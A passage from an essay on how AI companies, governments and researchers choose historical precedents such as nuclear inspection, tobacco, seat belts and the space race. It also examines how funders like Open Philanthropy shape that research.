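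Later that year, Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and called this perhaps the worst mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. Coal and gas have killed far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, so too much caution may have done a great deal of harm. How much of that harm regulation caused is disputed. American utilities began to cancel reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

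### What senators heard

At the first of six Senate hearings on AI oversight, in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atomic bomb. OpenAI's Sam Altman hoped it would be like the printing press. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) sorts short passages from all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, into themes. The study shows what kind of story historical precedents had to fit into, though it did not count the precedents themselves.

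Leach found that industry witnesses often used three ideas, which senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, doubted that a pause would happen, because he saw AI as like the Gold Rush, with everyone racing for the gold and few law enforcers to stop crimes. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects fake media, contrasted China's state-driven approach with the market-driven approach America has historically taken. His contrast omits the American agencies that approve drugs and aircraft.

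The study is less convincing about how far industry dominated the hearings. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among 16 witnesses. But the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes 11 of them as technology industry, three of those only partly. It lists two others as former industry members, who came to the last hearing to offer an insider's view.

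Senators also didn't simply adopt the companies' conclusions. Comparing AI to a gold rush without sheriffs can also support regulation, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced AI models. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't measure how often each idea came up, or whether senators believed it before hearing the witnesses. Leach also assumes that AI will never deliver what was promised, which has become hard to defend as the technology has advanced.

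In the conference talk *False Parallels*, Finn (2025), a historian at the University of Luxembourg, found that some people use historical comparisons to argue for caution. But the comparisons often serve to make AI seem normal, for example by presenting ChatGPT as just the new calculator or an image generator as the new camera. Finn named OpenAI's chief technology officer and Microsoft's president among the industry leaders who had used history to play down disruption and present technological change as inevitable.

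Reassuring precedents such as the calculator fit the way companies talk about their products better than the way OpenAI talks about policy. The calculator may reassure a customer who is nervous about a new tool, but it gives governments no reason to attempt something like the New Deal. When OpenAI wanted ambitious policy, it compared AI to the greatest upheavals of the industrial age. A company can use both kinds of precedent sincerely, since the same technology may be ordinary in a classroom and revolutionary for the whole economy. They become inconsistent only if the company uses the calculator to resist rules and the industrial revolution to obtain subsidies.

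Finn thinks historians should offer better comparisons instead of rejecting every comparison. Google's researchers make a similar suggestion in *AI is (not) the new*. They argue that most comparisons don't specify which property of the old technology matters, and that governments then design policies around the wrong one. OpenAI's comparison of AI to the car has this problem. It supports public spending on power lines if the relevant property is that cars needed roads, and national rules if it is that cars crossed state borders. Neither property affects whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

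### Innocent reasons for changing precedents

A company that cites the IAEA one year and the Red Flag Act another may be answering different questions. OpenAI used nuclear inspection when it discussed relations between countries, the car when it discussed American industry, and the New Deal when it discussed who would share the wealth. OpenAI cited the IAEA again in 2026, which supports this explanation, because a company that had abandoned its old view for a more profitable one would have had no reason to return to the comparison.

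The explanation works less well when the question stays the same. OpenAI and its leaders have given three different answers on who should be able to stop a dangerous model. In 2023, Altman and his co-founders wanted an international authority that could restrict the deployment of the most powerful systems, and suggested that individual countries could start by adopting the same measures. In January 2025, OpenAI proposed voluntary testing for American companies. By June 2026, it wanted compulsory testing, but with no power to block a release.

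OpenAI's 2026 answer is stricter than the one before it, so its answers do not show a steady retreat from regulation. OpenAI may have become more worried as its models improved. It also had a new commercial reason to want a federal law, because several states had begun to write their own.

The people at OpenAI also changed. At least five of the nine people named in the 2023 post as authors or in its acknowledgements had left OpenAI or its board by January 2025, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the post's three authors. Lehane joined in 2024. New people may have brought different precedents with them, without anyone changing their mind to suit the company, but a company's interests can also affect who is hired and who leaves.

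A precedent that seems to go against a company's interest sometimes serves it. Strict rules can keep out competitors, a confession can improve the company's reputation, and a proposal for a world authority may place no burden on the company until other governments agree to it. But if a critic counts lenient and strict precedents equally as proof of self-interest, no precedent the company chose could be evidence against the critic's theory.

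A better test is whether the policy attached to the precedent would cost the company anything soon. OpenAI's paper on the New Deal does badly on this test because it proposes a public wealth fund but leaves open how to pay for it. Yet Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* reports that the company had annualized revenue of $25 billion and was preparing to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. At that valuation, Altman's tax would take about $25 billion worth of shares in the first year.

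## Which precedents governments and official reports choose

Governments also gain or lose from the precedents they cite, though more often power than money. A state that regulates AI loses authority if Congress overrides its laws, and an energy department gains work if AI becomes a national project.

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophic harms. He argued that it would curtail innovation (CalMatters, 2025). At the same time, he commissioned an official study from a group of experts, so he had a veto to defend when the work began. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the following June, relies heavily on precedents. It uses six past technologies to argue that AI companies should disclose more, let outsiders check their claims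 and report accidents.

*California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), from the Office of the Governor of California, had already presented the draft as a sign of state leadership. A finding that safety rules and innovation go together suited a governor who wanted credit for both. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the group's three leaders, had a different interest. She had co-founded an AI company and publicly opposed SB 1047, which makes her support for more disclosure somewhat more credible.

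### Three failures and three successes

The first of three long cases is internet security. The early internet served a small community whose members trusted one another, so its designers gave security little attention. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and reached 5 to 10 per cent of those machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices are hard to undo and that governments should act before the "policy window" closes.

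The Morris worm is an awkward illustration, because it exploited weak passwords and bugs in particular programs, which administrators could fix within days. Email would have been a better one, because it is still difficult to verify who sent a message. The damage estimate is also inconsistent, since Bommasani and colleagues put the annual cost of the missed opportunity in the millions of dollars but then cite losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be more than $250 billion.

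The second long case is tobacco, whose makers hid what they knew about its danger. The third is fossil fuels. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to global warming and described a 25 per cent rise in its concentration by 2000 as realistic. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use simulations to anticipate harm and that outsiders should check what companies know.

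The simulations were useful, though the 1968 forecast was too high, as concentrations rose by about 14 per cent. But climate scientists could rely on well-understood physics, and nobody has an equivalent theory of what a larger AI model will do. The lesson about outside checks is weaker, because governments had an outside assessment and still did little for decades. Bommasani and colleagues mention that independent scientists had reached the same conclusions as the company.

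The three short cases are successes. In the first, regulators test pesticides for toxicity, review them as knowledge improves, and combine fines with help for farmers. California's farms still earned $59.4 billion in 2023. This account leaves out DBCP, a pesticide that caused infertility in many workers at a plant in Lathrop, California. Its makers had known since the 1950s that it damaged the testes of laboratory animals, but the workers discovered the problem only in 1977. The European Environment Agency includes DBCP among its late lessons.

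The second success is building codes, which prescribe details as small as the height of a stair, yet "homes get built every day." Within two weeks of the report's publication, Newsom signed a law that froze most changes to California's residential building standards until 2031 to make housing cheaper. Codes may still be worth their cost, but Newsom evidently thought it was significant.

The third precedent is seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the industry's opposition. As late as 1984, 65 per cent of Americans in one poll opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Belts have since saved an estimated 8,900 lives a year without making cars less useful. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the choice between safety and innovation is a false one.

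That is true of a cheap device that doesn't change the rest of the car. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is similar, but a rule that delays a model's release is not. One federal seat belt rule also failed. It kept many 1974 cars from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress ended the requirement that year.

### How the group chose its cases

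Bommasani and colleagues say they chose episodes within each long case by looking for "critical junctures", moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. They studied documents from the time as well as later scholarship. But they do not explain why they chose these six technologies or name any they rejected.

Their method for choosing episodes favours regulation, because someone who looks only at moments when a rule could have prevented harm will rarely find one where a rule caused harm. None of the six cases involves a false alarm or an industry that early rules held back. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which critics of regulation often cite, would both have been reasonable candidates. The six cases can show that disclosure and outside checks sometimes help, but they give little evidence of how often regulation goes wrong.

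The group wrote that it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco and oil companies, and noted that many AI companies had published safety frameworks. This disclaimer is consistent with the argument, because a company can have a financial reason to play down a risk even if its managers are honest.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the submissions. Some commenters argued that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies, since they publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. This argument has some merit, because tobacco companies did not publish alarming results about their own cigarettes. But in a 1954 newspaper advertisement, they did pledge to put their customers' health above every other consideration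 and to pay for research.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubted in its comment that voluntary disclosure would last. It pointed out that companies might break their commitments as their business incentives changed, and that some had already begun to disclose less.

Other commenters objected that the cases described successful policies and left out failures, and they proposed different cases. This is an odd description of the tobacco case, unless by "failures" they meant regulation that did harm. Bommasani and colleagues summarize the comments without naming the commenters or listing the proposed cases. They don't mention adding any technology in their account of the changes to the historical section.

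Several organisations published their comments, and some found support for their own plans in the group's history:

- Fathom, which had sponsored a California bill to create private certification bodies for AI, quoted the internet case on the drawbacks of leaving new technologies to the courts. Certified companies would gain a defence against negligence claims. The tobacco case is a reason to be wary of this, because lawsuits exposed the companies' files.
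- The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, repeated the lesson that early design choices last and used it to argue for open research. In the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, three of the five examples of good open models are IBM's.
- The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure, agreed that secrecy in the tobacco and energy industries had endangered the public. The Transparency Coalition's *California’s AI Working Group Report is good* also asked for more research on incentives in other industries, and recommended product liability laws for AI.

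A lesson as general as "early choices matter" can support almost any policy. Interested parties can also argue without a precedent. For example, the trade group ACT | The App Association (2025) said the draft's focus on training data might be excessive, but did not discuss any of the historical cases.

Critics also used the group's precedents against the governor. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) compared Newsom's decision to commission a report with the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Harris had reviewed the draft report, and both writers supported AI bills then before the legislature. The comparison was too harsh, because Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the report appeared. That law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But it left out the liability for catastrophes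 that SB 1047 would have created, so their complaint about liability was fair.

### State or national rules?

The group added material on state and federal power when it revised the draft. The final version's tobacco case includes the claim that weaker federal regulation preempted states' efforts to respond to the harm. The revision came out in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Newsom opposed the ban. The debate made the subject more relevant, but the lesson also favoured the government that had asked for the report.

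The claim about tobacco is partly right. A 1965 federal law put a mild caution on cigarette packets and prevented states from requiring any other health warning there. But Bommasani and colleagues describe only one state measure, a proposed South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on packets. Congress also overrode a stronger federal rule that had come closer to taking effect, a 1964 Federal Trade Commission order requiring warnings that smoking could cause death from cancer. The episode shows that a legislature under pressure from an industry can weaken the rules of both states and federal agencies.

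States have sometimes been the weaker regulators. In the 1980s and 1990s, tobacco companies persuaded many state legislatures to override stricter city rules on smoking. Bommasani and colleagues call the federal warning label the first regulation of the industry, but about 15 states had banned cigarette sales between the 1890s and the 1920s, and all later repealed the bans. After 1965, states could still tax cigarettes and restrict smoking in public places, and those measures probably reduced smoking more than a stronger label would have.

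OpenAI, which wants national rules, prefers precedents from the history of roads. Besides comparing AI with early cars, OpenAI (2024) proposed a National Transmission Highway Act, as ambitious as the 1956 law that launched the interstate highways, to expand power lines, fibre connections and gas pipelines. The 1956 law is a good precedent for federal spending on infrastructure, since Washington paid about 90 per cent of the cost, but a poor one for preemption, because the states built the highways and still own them.

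In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a similar approach, telling federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award some kinds of funding. But Congress had used the threat to make state safety laws stricter, while the Action Plan discourages strict ones.

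Seat belts are a better precedent for dividing power between the federal government and the states than tobacco or highways, though Bommasani and colleagues don't use them that way. Wisconsin passed a law in 1961 that required belts in the front seats of new cars. Other states followed, carmakers began to fit front belts as standard, and a federal rule came into force in 1968. The rule overrode conflicting state rules on how to build cars, but let the states decide whether people had to wear the belts. New York was the first state to require people to wear them, in 1984, and New Hampshire still doesn't require adults to.

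OpenAI could cite this history too, because the "reverse federalism" that Lehane recommends also puts state laws first and a national standard later. The sequence worked for seat belts because Congress also created a regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for the whole car. Whether it would work for AI depends on what replaces the state laws.

The 2026 proposals differ in how much state law they would override. The Great American AI Act, a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would preempt state rules on AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI products. The White House's framework, as described in the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, has no time limit. The framework would stop states from regulating AI development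 or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, but would preserve general laws on fraud and child protection.

The framework also advises Congress not to create a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In this respect it is closer to the cigarette law of 1965, which replaced stronger rules with a weak one, than to the car safety law of 1966, which came with a regulator. Existing agencies could do some of a new agency's work, but only if they have the powers and staff.

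California has used its own record as a precedent. In November 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) told congressional leaders that the state was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies, and argued that this showed sensible state rules could coexist with innovation. The figure is good evidence against the claim that any regulation drives companies away, but weaker evidence about AI laws, because most of these companies settled in California before it had many such laws, and for other reasons, such as its universities and investors.

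### Races, crash programmes and shared institutions

National governments and international bodies often use a precedent to describe what kind of project AI should be. The choice of precedent can affect who receives funding and who takes charge.

| Precedent | Who has used it | What it supports | What it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space race | US AI Action Plan, 2025 | White House authority to speed up construction and remove rules | A public programme with a clear goal |
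| Manhattan Project | US order on the Genesis Mission, 2025 | The Energy Department's standing and its laboratories' budgets | A secret wartime effort to build one weapon |
| CERN | European Commission, 2024 and 2025 | A European research body and €20 billion for large computing centres | Open research with equipment too expensive for one country |
| IAEA | UN Secretary-General, 2023 | A new UN agency with some authority over AI | A technology that needs scarce materials inspectors can track |
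| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | UN Secretary-General, 2023 | The UN's standing as a source of agreed science | A dispute in which governments need a shared account of the evidence |

The Action Plan says that the United States must win the AI race just as it won the space race. The government paid for the race to the moon, and NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at more than 4 per cent in 1966, whereas most of the money for American AI comes from companies. The space race is therefore a better argument for a large public programme than for removing regulations. It also had a clear finish line. Nobody has agreed on what would count as winning in AI, so a government can cite the race as a reason to resist precautions indefinitely.

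A different episode from the same race supports precautions. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo spacecraft during a ground test. NASA flew no astronauts for about 20 months while engineers redesigned the craft, but it still landed astronauts on the moon before the Soviet Union could. A country with a smaller lead might lose a race after such a delay.

In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked him to imagine how hard winning the space race would have been if regulations had burdened California's aerospace industry. The industry did have local rules to follow. Los Angeles County, where North American Aviation built the Apollo command module, had run its own air pollution agency since 1947 and restricted industrial solvents in 1966. OpenAI's hypothetical is not evidence that fifty different AI laws would be harmful, though the county's rules don't prove such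 laws would be harmless either, because they didn't cover spacecraft design.

Governments can also misjudge their rivals. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but the United States had more. Some American officials had made the opposite mistake in the 1940s. Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that they believed their country could keep its monopoly on nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A government therefore needs current evidence to judge how close China is, because it can't learn this from a comparison with the Cold War.

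In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI and the Energy Department's data and supercomputers for scientific research. In his order, he compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and says the wartime project laid the foundation for the department and its laboratories. The precedent flatters the department, which will run the programme, but also invites a comparison of budgets. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money, while the order provides no new money.

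The Human Genome Project would have been a closer match for the Genesis Mission than the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department helped start it in the 1980s, and like the Genesis Mission, it was a large scientific effort that relied on computers and shared data. Its scientists released their results quickly and publicly, whereas the Manhattan Project worked in secret. The choice of precedent matters if the Genesis Mission has to decide whether outsiders may use its data and models.

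A year earlier, a congressional commission on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. The commission exists to study the security risks of America's relationship with China, so a military precedent was a natural choice. The precedent fits this proposal better than it fits the Genesis Mission, because the commission had a single goal and a rival in mind. But the Manhattan Project's history also suggests that a programme set up to win a race may be hard to stop when the rival drops out. The project began partly from fear of a German bomb, and it continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

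European leaders have preferred CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025 she used the comparison again for a public-private plan to build very large computing centres. CERN's founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. That makes CERN a better precedent for the research council than for the computing centres, where rival companies would train models.

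Airbus would be a more natural precedent for the computing centres, since European governments backed it to compete with American planemakers. So would Quaero, a Franco-German search engine project announced in 2005 to compete with Google. Germany withdrew within two years, and Quaero never became a serious rival. CERN, Airbus and Quaero are all possible precedents for a European AI project, but a politician asking for €20 billion has little reason to mention Quaero.

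In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that a new body for AI could be modelled on the IAEA, the UN's aviation agency or the IPCC. These bodies have very different powers, since the IAEA inspects nuclear sites and the IPCC only assesses research. Member states chose something closer to the IPCC. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year without prescribing policy. Governments give up little authority to such a panel, which helps to explain why they could agree on it. The annual schedule also suits AI better than the IPCC's practice of publishing a full assessment every five to seven years.

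China's government has drawn on a more recent precedent, its "Internet Plus" policy of 2015. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which takes its name from the earlier one, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The comparison supports the authority of ministries and local governments to promote AI across the economy. It fits the spread of online shopping and mobile payments well, but it leaves out the government's crackdown on internet companies from late 2020, which wiped out much of their market value. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping also called for a "new whole-nation system" to develop AI, a phrase that Chinese commentators often trace to a military precedent, the state programme that built the country's first nuclear weapons and satellite.

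### RAND's conditions for using a precedent

In a study for RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, Vermeer is more careful about when a precedent applies. The study compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer says these four were chosen because influential people were already proposing to copy the way governments had handled them, and because they differ enough to offer varied lessons.

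Vermeer then sets out three possible futures for AI and matches each with a precedent.

| If AI... | Precedent to consider | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| could do broad harm, takes great resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology | Governments may not agree on how serious the danger is |
| poses little risk | The internet | Rival countries may not share its builders' habit of openness |
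| could do great harm but is easy to develop | Genetic engineering | Agreement becomes harder when ethics and commercial interests are at stake |

Encryption serves mainly as a warning. The United States tried to stop the spread of strong encryption by controlling exports, but the software and knowledge spread anyway, and the controls put national security in conflict with the economy. Vermeer thinks attempts to control AI model files could fail in the same way.

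With these conditions, people can argue about facts instead of just citing the precedents they prefer. Someone who wants an IAEA for AI has to show that the danger is serious, that other governments accept this, and that inspectors would have something physical to inspect, most obviously computer chips. But one AI model can fit two of Vermeer's futures at different times. Training it may take a huge data centre that inspectors could find, while anyone who obtains a copy of the finished model can run it on much less equipment. Nuclear controls may therefore be a useful precedent until someone releases or steals the model, and encryption a better one afterwards.

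The internet is the only technology that both Vermeer and the California group (Bommasani and colleagues) studied at length. Vermeer emphasises how well private groups governed it through shared technical standards, while the California group emphasises the security flaws that remained. Both are right about part of its history, and Vermeer's condition helps to reconcile them. The builders' relaxed approach worked while little depended on the network, but became dangerous once hospitals and banks relied on it.

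Because Vermeer starts from the technologies that influential people cite, the study will miss any relevant ones they leave out. It omits tobacco, medicines and banking, although each would help someone decide how far to trust companies' own safety tests.

Vermeer's account of genetic engineering also stops too early. It treats the pause before the Asilomar meeting of 1975 as a success and notes that the Soviet delegation joined the consensus. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used the new genetic techniques. The scientists' agreement may have made civilian laboratories safer, but it did not reveal what a government was doing in secret. This matters for Vermeer's third future, in which dangerous AI is easy to develop and governments would rely heavily on shared norms.

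A few weeks after Vermeer's study came out, Akash Wasil and colleagues published a comparison of international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. They recorded the powers each agreement created and the times countries broke it. Such failures matter to anyone proposing an IAEA for AI. In the 1980s, Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons while the agency's inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA approved a model agreement for more intrusive inspections only in 1997, after the secret work had come to light, and each country could still decide whether to accept it.

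## Who pays for historical research on AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, covers 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history, including the comparison by Wasil and colleagues. Such work takes months and earns little, so it usually needs funding, and funders can influence which technologies researchers study.

### Forty-three works on one technology

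Hatz searched two databases of journal articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that mentioned artificial intelligence together with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" or "IAEA". The web searches also used phrases like "lessons from" and "historical precedent". Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear field, but excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, contained no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

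These rules favour people who find nuclear history useful. A historian who studied the IAEA and concluded that it offered no lessons for AI might make no recommendations, and their work would then not qualify for the review. Many of the 43 works criticize the idea of an "IAEA for AI", but they tend to suggest an alternative.

The review sorts the works by the problem they address:

- how people tried to control a powerful technology in its first years, including by keeping it secret
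- how rival powers might deter each other, for example by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed to dominate the world through superintelligence
- what international bodies and treaties could do
- how governments can make an industry safe at home, through audits, liability and accident reports

A common objection is that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Hatz answers that the differences can be informative too. Nuclear inspectors can look for radioactivity, but computer chips give off none. Someone can also copy a finished AI model, which has no real parallel in uranium. Studying nuclear inspections can reveal these differences, which is useful even if they mean that similar inspections would fail for AI.

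That is a fair defence of any single study, but it makes the comparison very hard to criticise. If similarities are reasons to copy a nuclear policy and differences are reasons not to, no result could show that the researcher should have studied another technology. Knowing that one method would fail is also little help in finding one that would work.

The early history of electricity might have provided some precedents. In 1881 New York's fire insurers published rules for safe wiring, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules. By 1898 Underwriters Laboratories was publishing a list of electrical devices that had passed its tests. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, private insurers would not carry the whole risk of a disaster, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability. The two histories support nearly opposite conclusions about whether insurers could make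 AI safer. Which is the better guide depends on whether AI accidents turn out to be more like house fires or nuclear meltdowns.

Some people in the debate over electricity also had a financial stake in it. After several deaths from overhead wires in New York, Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, said he would like to prohibit alternating current.

A review limited to nuclear works can't show how instructive electricity, medicine or banking would have been. Hatz's choice of nuclear works is natural, since Hatz is affiliated with Uppsala's centre for nuclear disarmament.

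### Six studies and their hosts

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Katja Grace's study of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilárd had a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing the risk. Grace found that his predictions were good but his efforts had mixed results. He took out a secret patent, but it neither kept the idea quiet nor interested the military. He persuaded many physicists to withhold their results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. He and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee that followed doesn't seem to have caused the American programme to accelerate later. Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but it fell far behind for other reasons anyway.

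MIRI had more to gain from the heroic version, but it chose its cases sensibly. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace describes the project as an investigation into early efforts to avert predicted problems. Cases chosen this way could include both true warnings and false alarms, and MIRI's Asilomar study found a false alarm. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis have judged the physicists more harshly. *Linkpost*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes their report on how Szilárd and other scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb.

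In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan and the proposals that led up to it. They named aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications and the internet as other technologies that governments had tried or considered controlling internationally. They preferred nuclear technology partly because many people at the time saw it as a threat to human existence. That makes nuclear technology a good match for AI if someone already believes AI is such a threat, but the comparison can't help anyone decide whether it is. They also list many differences between the two technologies and warn that the episode is, to some extent, a single observation.

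In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) is more hopeful about this last problem. He calls the bomb "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers in the war tried to build one. But the five programmes were not independent. For two years the Americans overlooked that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, until the British told them. Britain later moved its experts into the American project, and Soviet spies copied from both.

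Ord argues from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that nobody should put off work on AI safety until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because secrets will leak and rivals will stay close behind. But even with excellent spies, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Ord himself says most of the difficulty lay in the industrial effort, and separating uranium took about 60 per cent of the project's budget. The argument is stronger if a rival can steal a finished AI model.

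The other three studies in the table come from different kinds of institution. Vermeer credits "gifts from RAND supporters" but does not name the donors. Adam Thierer's 2023 paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, presented American internet policy in the 1990s as the model for AI. The same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how AI affects people and society, published a study of the US Food and Drug Administration.

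| Study | Host and funding | Past technology | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | MIRI | Nuclear physics before the bomb | Szilárd predicted well but had mixed success in reducing the risk |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; no funder named | International control of atomic energy | Radical plans can win wide support, but it may be weak or cynical |
| Ord | Future of Humanity Institute; no funder named | The atomic bomb | Secrets leak, so safety work should start early |
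| Vermeer | RAND; gifts from unnamed supporters | Nuclear technology, the internet, encryption, genetic engineering | The right precedent depends on what AI turns out to be like |
| Thierer | R Street Institute; companies and foundations among its donors | The early internet | Light rules let a new industry flourish |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Nuffield Foundation | Medicines and medical devices | Regulators should check the riskiest models before release |

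These six are illustrations rather than a representative sample, so another six might look different. Thierer, Ord and the Ada Lovelace Institute reached the conclusions one would expect from their hosts' outlooks, but Grace did not. The host's outlook is a better guide to which technology is studied than to what the study concludes. For example, a free-market institute is unlikely to spend a year studying the approval of medicines unless it aims to show how much approval costs.

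The nuclear studies also come from a small circle. Hatz cites three works on the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, by Grace, by Ord, and by Zaidi and Dafoe. All three came from institutes concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Ord thanks Grace for comments. Zaidi and Dafoe thank Ord and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI when Grace was doing her interviews and later joined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Scholars normally help one another, and these ones disagree about a good deal, but their agreement that the bomb is worth studying counts for less than if they had reached it independently.

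The choice of precedents also spreads to newcomers, as methods do in Holman and Bruner's model. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reprints parts of Zaidi and Dafoe's paper in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

### The main philanthropic funder

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. It was a major supporter of the Future of Humanity Institute, although neither Ord nor Zaidi and Dafoe mention this. Most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. The funder therefore has ties to a company that sells AI as well as to people who warn about it.

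Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began paying for historical research before it spent much on AI. It recalls looking for research on what had made great philanthropy succeed, finding surprisingly little, and commissioning historians to study major successes, from nuclear nonproliferation to the campaign for same-sex marriage. The original plan, in Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's History of Philanthropy/Philanthropy Journalism Project*, was better balanced because it included a list of 20 major failures.

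A foundation has an interest in histories that show foundations changing the world, but this one hired Ben Soskis, a historian who doubted how much anyone could prove. In HistPhil's *Philanthropy and Historical Research* (2015), he asked whether the historical record limits what can be claimed about impact. According to Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy*, the funder also put its internal review of one of his studies online, something few of the companies that paid for histories of asbestos or lead would have done.

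Open Philanthropy's largest effort on precedents for AI started in May 2023. In *Seeking Paid Case Studies on Standards* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, offered the organization's money for studies of safety standards in other industries. He hoped that AI companies would adopt voluntary standards that might later become law. The pay was at least $75 an hour for up to 50 hours per study, and no expertise in the subject was required.

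Karnofsky's *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (2024) reports that the call produced several dozen studies. The public list has 40, most of which the project paid for. Only six are listed under nuclear technology. The rest cover subjects as varied as drug approval, bank regulation, crash tests, fair trade and drug testing in boxing. This range is far wider than Hatz's, which counts against the idea that safety funders care only about nuclear weapons. The list also includes a false alarm, NASA's 1969 precautions against life from the moon.

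Karnofsky's call for case studies leaned in favor of standards. He wrote that the studies could help a lot "with making AI safety standards work", which assumes that there should be some. He asked for failures as well as successes, but his example of a failure was credit ratings that had been too lenient, not a standard so strict that it did harm. He was especially interested in voluntary standards that had helped shape later regulation. He also asked whether there is much precedent for this, but cases chosen because it happened can't show how common it is.

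Karnofsky also had a personal interest. The people he thanked for ideas included his wife, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and he joined the company in 2025. Anthropic published a voluntary safety policy four months after the call. Voluntary standards that later become law would suit a company that already follows them, though Karnofsky could also have favoured them for the reasons he gave at length.

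Paying non-experts for historical research can lead to factual mistakes. The call originally repeated a claim that regulators work every day inside some financial companies, then withdrew it as probably wrong. A historian of banking would have known that large American banks do have resident examiners, as Anthropic noted when it compared METR's staff to them.

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who advised Congress on AI. It also reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, while RAND was helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics complained that the money drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and toward speculative catastrophes. Outsiders can't tell whether any of it paid for Vermeer's study, because the phrase "RAND supporters" doesn't identify the donors.

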